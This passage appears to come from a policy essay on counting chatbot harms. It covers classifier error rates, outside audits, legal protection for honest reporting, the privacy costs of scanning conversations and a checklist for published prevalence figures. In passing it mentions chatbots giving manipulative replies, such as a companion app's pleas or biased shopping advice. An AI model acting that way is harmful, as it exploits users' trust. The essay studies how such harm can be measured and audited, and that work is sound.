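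Common definitions would remove one source of confusion. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, found that voluntary reporting in health care had missed incidents and produced data that couldn't be compared. It recommends a standard classification for AI incidents. But even with identical definitions, the two companies in the example could publish figures that differ by a factor of four.

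Publishing error rates addresses this more directly. If both companies had to state their classifier's sensitivity, anyone could divide 30,000 by 0.60 and 7,500 by 0.15 and get 50,000 each time. A company would then gain nothing by using a poor classifier, and its estimate would have a wider margin of error. The weakness is that each company would be measuring its own classifier's sensitivity.

Outside auditors could test every company's classifier on the same 400 manipulative conversations to measure its sensitivity, the share it catches. That would be enough to estimate a sensitivity of 60% to within about 5 percentage points. They would need new conversations each time, since a developer could otherwise train its classifier on the test. The conversations would also have to suit the product, because a classifier that catches a companion chatbot's pleas may miss a biased shopping recommendation.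 Measuring false alarms would take much more work, since for a rare harm auditors might have to check around 100,000 harmless conversations.

Another remedy is to protect companies that report honestly. Wei and Heim studied reporting systems in nine industries and found that few serve both learning and accountability, because the prospect of a fine deters people from volunteering information. They cite an estimate that 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft are reported, a higher rate than fraud investigators see. But pilots easily notice hitting a large bird and aren't blamed for it, whereas a developer that reports manipulation is disclosing a failure of its own product.

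The Commission says that reporting a serious incident under Article 55 is not an admission of wrongdoing, but this is weaker than immunity. Full immunity would go too far, because a company could protect itself from lawsuits by disclosing everything it had done wrong. A narrower rule might work if it barred regulators from treating a prevalence estimate as proof of a violation, but still let them investigate the conduct behind it and punish a company for concealing what it knew. This rule would do little to prevent bad publicity. Requiring every large developer to publish the same measure at the same time would help more, since no company would be the only one with a figure to criticize.

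### The case against reading intimate conversations

All of this assumes that developers should search private conversations for signs of harm, and there are serious objections to that. People tell chatbots things they have told nobody else. To find a few hundred manipulative replies in a million conversations, a classifier has to process all the others too. The classifier may also create sensitive information, because a label such as "possible delusion" attached to a named account could seriously harm the user if it leaked or reached an employer or insurer.

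Data kept for one purpose can also be used for another. In 2025, a US court hearing copyright claims against OpenAI ordered the company to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. If developers kept more conversations for longer to count harm, courts could order them to hand over more. Some users, including people with nowhere else to turn, might stop confiding in chatbots if they knew their conversations were being searched.

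Developers already scan conversations for safety reasons, but that doesn't justify keeping the account labels or having people read the transcripts. An estimate needs only totals, so developers can delete the labels once they have counted them, unless a user agrees to take part in a linked sample. They can also protect published totals with differential privacy, which adds random noise so that a figure reveals almost nothing about any one person. If each user can change the total by at most one, the noise at a common setting shifts it by only one or two people, which hardly matters when the total is 30,000.

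Adding noise to a published figure protects users' privacy only from people who read that figure. Validation is harder to reconcile with privacy, because the most accurate estimates require people to read many conversations, nearly all from users who weren't harmed. Relying on users who consent is less intrusive but may bias the test. Simulated conversations avoid the intrusion entirely, though they can differ from real ones. A reasonable compromise would be to use simulated and donated conversations for most of the testing, and let a few vetted reviewers read a small random sample of users' conversations with names removed. The added privacy is probably worth the wider margin of error.

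EU law provides a possible model. The July amendments let developers process sensitive personal data, such as health information, to find and correct bias. Developers must restrict access to the data, keep them from other parties, delete them afterward and show that other data wouldn't be enough. The exception doesn't cover measuring manipulation, so a developer would need another legal basis for that, such as explicit consent. Lawmakers could create a similar exception for counting harm, with the added condition that nobody uses the labels for advertising or to decide what a user may do.

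### What a published figure should state

Mengesha and colleagues suggest putting every monitoring question in one form: "Among [S] that [O], how many [R] per [T]?" The letters stand for the subjects at risk, their opportunity to be harmed, the event to count and the period. For example: among adults in France who used a companion app, how many lost money because of something it told them, per calendar year? A published prevalence figure should answer a question this specific and also state how far the answer can be trusted. At a minimum, it should include:

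1. The product and version, the country and ages covered, and whether the figure is a share of users, conversations or messages.
2. The definition of the event, with a borderline example that counts and one that doesn't, and whether the figure measures exposure, potential harm or actual harm.
3. The dates covered, and whether one person can count more than once.
4. The source of the cases and who is missing from it, such as people who refused a survey, deleted their chats or left the service.
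5. The number of people or conversations examined and the number of cases found, before any weighting or scaling up.
6. The sensitivity and specificity of the classifier or survey question, how many cases and non-cases the researchers used to measure them, and who judged those.
7. A range that allows for wrong labels, false answers and refusals as well as chance.
8. Any assumed reporting rate or similar multiplier, where it came from, and the result with a plausible alternative.
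9. Changes since the previous figure to the chatbot, the classifier, the questions or the complaint form.
10. Who did the counting, who paid for it, and whether the company could block publication.

The best-known figures don't yet meet this standard. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. It gave a unit and a period, but no error rates for identifying those users. The Claude study by Sharma and colleagues meets more of the standard, with a dated sample, published definitions and a description of what the screening removed. It mainly falls short on the sixth item, because its validation test was too small to measure false alarms.
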